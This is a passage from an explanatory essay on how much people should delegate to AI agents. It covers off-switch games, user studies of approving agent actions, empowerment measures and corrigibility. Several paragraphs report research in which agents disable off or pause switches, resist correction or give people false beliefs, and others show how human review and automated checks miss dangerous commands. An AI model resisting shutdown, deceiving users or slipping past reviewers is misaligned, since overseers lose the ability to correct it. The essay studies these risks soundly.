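0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e.

This is more than 1 only if e is below 6/13, or about 0.46. If e is above about 0.54, she would be better off if the agent did nothing.

The same logic gives the agent itself a reason to let her intervene. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell imagine a robot that can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The robot wants to serve the person but is unsure what she wants. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises the argument, her switching the robot off is evidence that carrying on would have been bad by the robot's own standards. In the example above, a robot with a perfect reviewer would wait, because waiting is worth 7 and acting is worth 1.

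This reason weakens as the agent becomes more confident. If it is 95 per cent sure that the action is good, acting without review is worth 8.5, and letting her review the action first is worth 9.5 if she never errs. Review is then worthwhile only if she errs less than about 10 per cent of the time. This calculation is sensible if the agent's confidence is justified, but an agent that has misunderstood her and is just as confident will make the same one. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot never disables its off switch when the person is fully rational. When she isn't, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

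The user may also know less than the agent. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an agent has no incentive to defer to a person if it can observe everything that person observes. An assistant that has read years of mail may well know more about a trip than the user remembers. But it can't directly observe how she feels about her manager, so it should have some reason to defer to her about him. Giving the user more information, or the agent less, can even make the agent less willing to defer.

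Developers of current assistants don't have to rely on the agent's incentives, since they can program it to stop and ask. How much this protects the user depends on how carefully she answers. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each approved or refused 12 actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one case, the user wants her auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file, but the request doesn't show that the agent earlier copied the raw invoices into that file.

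Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request. The last column of the table shows the value of review in the example above, calculated from the volunteers' approval rates. If a reviewer approves a share *a* of good actions and a share *b* of bad ones, review is worth 7*a* − 6*b*.

| What the request showed | Bad actions approved | Good actions approved | Median time | Value of review in the example |
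|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 s | 3.1 |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 s | 3.7 |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 s | 4.2 |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 s | 4.6 |

All four are better than acting without review but well below the 7 of a perfect reviewer. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, so the study mainly supports showing people more information. But people took longer when they had more information, and an agent can't ask for half a minute of attention at every step.

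In Yan's study, people who decided on every action approved 94 per cent of requested actions and about 40 per cent of unrequested ones. Some approvals of unrequested actions may have been reasonable, since a person can welcome an action she didn't ask for. But people also approve actions they have said they don't want. In the group that wrote rules, participants were asked to approve 56 unrequested actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

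Participants in both studies knew their job was to review. Programmers who want to get on with their work seem much less careful. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

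If a reviewer approves 97 per cent of good actions and 86 per cent of bad ones, review is worth 1.6 in the example. Late in a long session, when she approves 95 per cent of bad actions, it is worth 1.1. That is barely more than acting without asking, even before counting the time she spends answering. The approval rates combine ordinary users with paid testers, who had no project of their own to protect, so they give only a rough idea of what approval is worth.

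Approval can also mislead an agent that learns from it. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or a need to avoid delay, rather than because they trust the agent more. Their approvals can therefore be poor evidence of what they prefer.

Anthropic addresses careless review by replacing most of it with an automated check, which stopped 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands. That figure comes from the company's announcement of its own product, but the gap between the check and careless review is very large. The check looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's working environment, which nearly every programmer would want to stop. It has no comparable way to spot a friendly, accurate email that happens to reveal a secret. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) finds that commercial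 agents often make users choose between constant requests and an automated reviewer they can hardly control.

When a model and the user share the decisions, the user may still decide carelessly. In a third group of Yan's study, a model approved eight routine actions and referred the other ten to the person, including all seven that were unrequested. People had fewer actions to review but still approved 46 per cent of the unrequested ones, no better than the group that reviewed every action. What the agent asks about may matter more than how often it asks. Anthropic's users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, but only 3 per cent of individual requests.

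### Keeping the user's options open

Suppose the agent has to buy the Lisbon ticket today and doesn't know whether the traveller will go. A refundable ticket lets her go or stay, so it is useful to her either way. More generally, an agent could help her by increasing what she is able to do, without working out what she wants.

Researchers call this empowerment. In the original definition, from 2005, a person's empowerment is the greatest amount of information her actions can carry about what happens next. It is zero if nothing she does makes a difference. Exact values are hard to compute, so *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (Du et al., 2020) estimates empowerment from how widely outcomes vary when the person acts at random. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) trains a program to approximate it.

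Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count the goals a person could reach if she wanted to. For each possible goal g, let V(g) be the probability that she would succeed. Her power, in bits, is then

W = log₂ Σ V(g)², summed over all the goals g.

With a refundable ticket, she can either go or stay with certainty, so W = log₂ 2 = 1. If she could only choose between two coin tosses, each deciding between two different cities, four goals would be possible, each with probability 0.5, and W would be log₂ (4 × 0.5²) = 0. Squaring the probabilities makes the agent prefer a few dependable options to many uncertain ones.

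One test of this idea used a small simulated grid where a locked door separated a person from her goal. The robot didn't know the goal and treated every open square as a place she might want to reach. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. This is a proof of concept with one person and one door, and opening the door didn't conflict with anything she might have wanted.

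The approach can also give sensible advice about the manager's question. If the agent tells him about the interview, the traveller may lose her current job, and the agent can't take the message back. A vague reply keeps both jobs possible. The agent can work this out without knowing which job she prefers, but it still needs to know just as much about her circumstances, including that the interview is for a job and how her manager would probably react.

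Too many options can leave her worse off, because people choose less accurately from long lists. Heitzig and Potham's measure allows for this. Suppose that each hotel suits a different goal, and that she picks the right one of k hotels with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), where β again measures how reliably she chooses. If β is 2, her power is highest with about six hotels, at 1.1 bits. With forty hotels it is almost zero, because she would pick the right one only 16 per cent of the time. The agent therefore has to know how reliably she chooses to decide how many hotels to list.

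Some options are dangerous, and a user who is trying to stop gambling may not want an agent that can open a betting account in seconds. Heitzig and Potham's robot would provide the means of self-harm only if it believed that the person was rational enough and very unlikely to use them. Other options are worth having only because the user can give them up, as she does when she accepts a job, promises to visit her sister or buys a cheap non-refundable fare. Their robot would ask for confirmation before an irreversible step and then obey. In one simple model, where the person errs 10 per cent of the time, it would ask twice.

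An agent of this kind might also resist correction. Heitzig and Potham find that their robot would usually keep its pause button working but disable a button that would destroy it, because a destroyed robot can't help anyone. If it estimated that it was very helpful, it might disable the pause button as well. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped those people reach more of their goals.

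A more cautious version gives the agent an ordinary task and penalises it for side effects. Krakovna and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, penalise an agent for making situations harder to reach than they would otherwise have been. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) penalise changes in the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals. With either penalty, the designer doesn't have to list everything the agent should leave alone. Needing such a list made it hard to stop an agent from sacrificing whatever its objective omits.

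The designer still has to set the size of the penalty. Suppose a weekend of freelance work adds 10 to the agent's score but rules out four other things the user could have done. With a penalty of 1 for each lost option, the net score is 6 and the agent accepts the work. With a penalty of 3, the net score is −2 and it declines. A very high penalty would stop the agent from booking anything, since every booking uses up money or time. And if one of the four options is the last chance to see a friend before he moves abroad, a simple count gives it the same weight as an afternoon of television. To give it more weight, the agent would need the knowledge of the user that the penalty was meant to replace.

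In *Corrigibility* (2017), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that a rough grasp of what a person wants may be enough if the agent stays correctable. He reasons that people generally want to stay informed, keep control of their resources and be able to fix an AI system's mistakes. An agent with only an approximate idea of a user's preferences can probably get these right because they are so common and basic. It will then help her find and correct its other errors, and its understanding of her will improve over time. Christiano compares this to a broad basin of attraction, in which many imperfect starting points lead to an acceptable result.

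If he is right, a designer should above all make sure that the agent understands a few general facts about its user, such as that she would want to know about an email from her sister or a payment she might regret. But the argument holds only if the agent's initial errors lie outside those few facts. *The Veto Variable* cites work by Carey showing that an agent with a wrong prior about a person's values or rationality can still resist correction, even in a framework designed to make it defer. The user must also notice a mistake before she can correct it. People rated a weaker negotiating agent's work as highly as a stronger one's, and few of Anthropic's testers noticed a dangerous command on their screen. Correcting the agent afterward also can't undo the message to her manager.

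### Matching delegation to the decision

A user can also keep for herself the decisions that require the most understanding of her. In *Who Are We Recommending To?*, Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026) propose three criteria for choosing these decisions: how well she can state her preferences in advance, how easily the agent can check the result against objective facts, and how serious and reversible a mistake would be. They illustrate the criteria with their own ratings of some everyday decisions.

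| Decision | Preferences can be stated | Result can be checked | Stakes | Suggested delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the usual printer paper | High | High | Low | Full |
| Pick a family health insurance plan | Medium | Medium | High | Medium to high |
| Find a birthday present for a sister | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Choose something to watch tonight | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Plan a honeymoon in Japan | Low | Low | High | Minimal |

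By these criteria, the traveller can safely delegate booking a direct flight below a fixed price. She should write the reply to her manager herself, because she can't easily say in advance what would sound right, the agent can't check how he reacts, and nobody can take the reply back once it's sent.

The researchers assigned the ratings by judgment, not experiment, and some are debatable. The ratings suggest delegating more of the choice of health insurance than of tonight's film, although a bad film wastes only an evening. An agent that weighed the value of asking the user against the bother to her would often pick the film without asking. One reason to leave that choice to her is that she may enjoy making it, which none of the three criteria covers.

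In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults how much of various tasks they would want an AI system to do if it could do them completely. Each person judged nine of the survey's 45 scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life. People who worried that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted to delegate less, even after the researchers accounted for trust and other factors. Trust in the agent had by far the strongest link with willingness to delegate, while concern about privacy had no independent link.

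On a scale from 0 (hand over none of the task) to 4 (hand over all of it), answers averaged 2.40 for travel, 2.37 for communication, 2.07 for personal finance, 1.95 for physical health, and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. Across all answers, 15 per cent favoured handing over the entire task and 16 per cent none of it.

Respondents also described how they would want the AI to work. In two thirds of the usable answers, they asked for help or collaboration, and in nearly half they asked the AI to carry out the task. A quarter of the answers included both requests. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and the person keeps the important decisions. One respondent, for example, wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but ask before confirming any. Yet only 9 per cent of the answers explicitly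 included a right to review, approve or overrule the AI's actions. Others may have taken that right for granted, but the figure is weak evidence that most people will insist on it.

The survey measured what people say they would delegate in imagined situations, so it can't show whether delegating would serve them well. Most respondents also already knew a good deal about AI. Communication had the largest share of people who would hand over the entire task, at 25 per cent, and it is also the area where the traveller's agent could do her the most harm. Someone who is happy for an agent to handle her messages probably has typical messages in mind rather than the one about Saturday.

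However, she doesn't have to delegate a whole area or even a whole task. The agent could arrange the dinner and the flights, but only draft the reply to her manager and leave her to send it. It wouldn't need to know that the interview is a secret, as long as she read every message to him and sent it herself.
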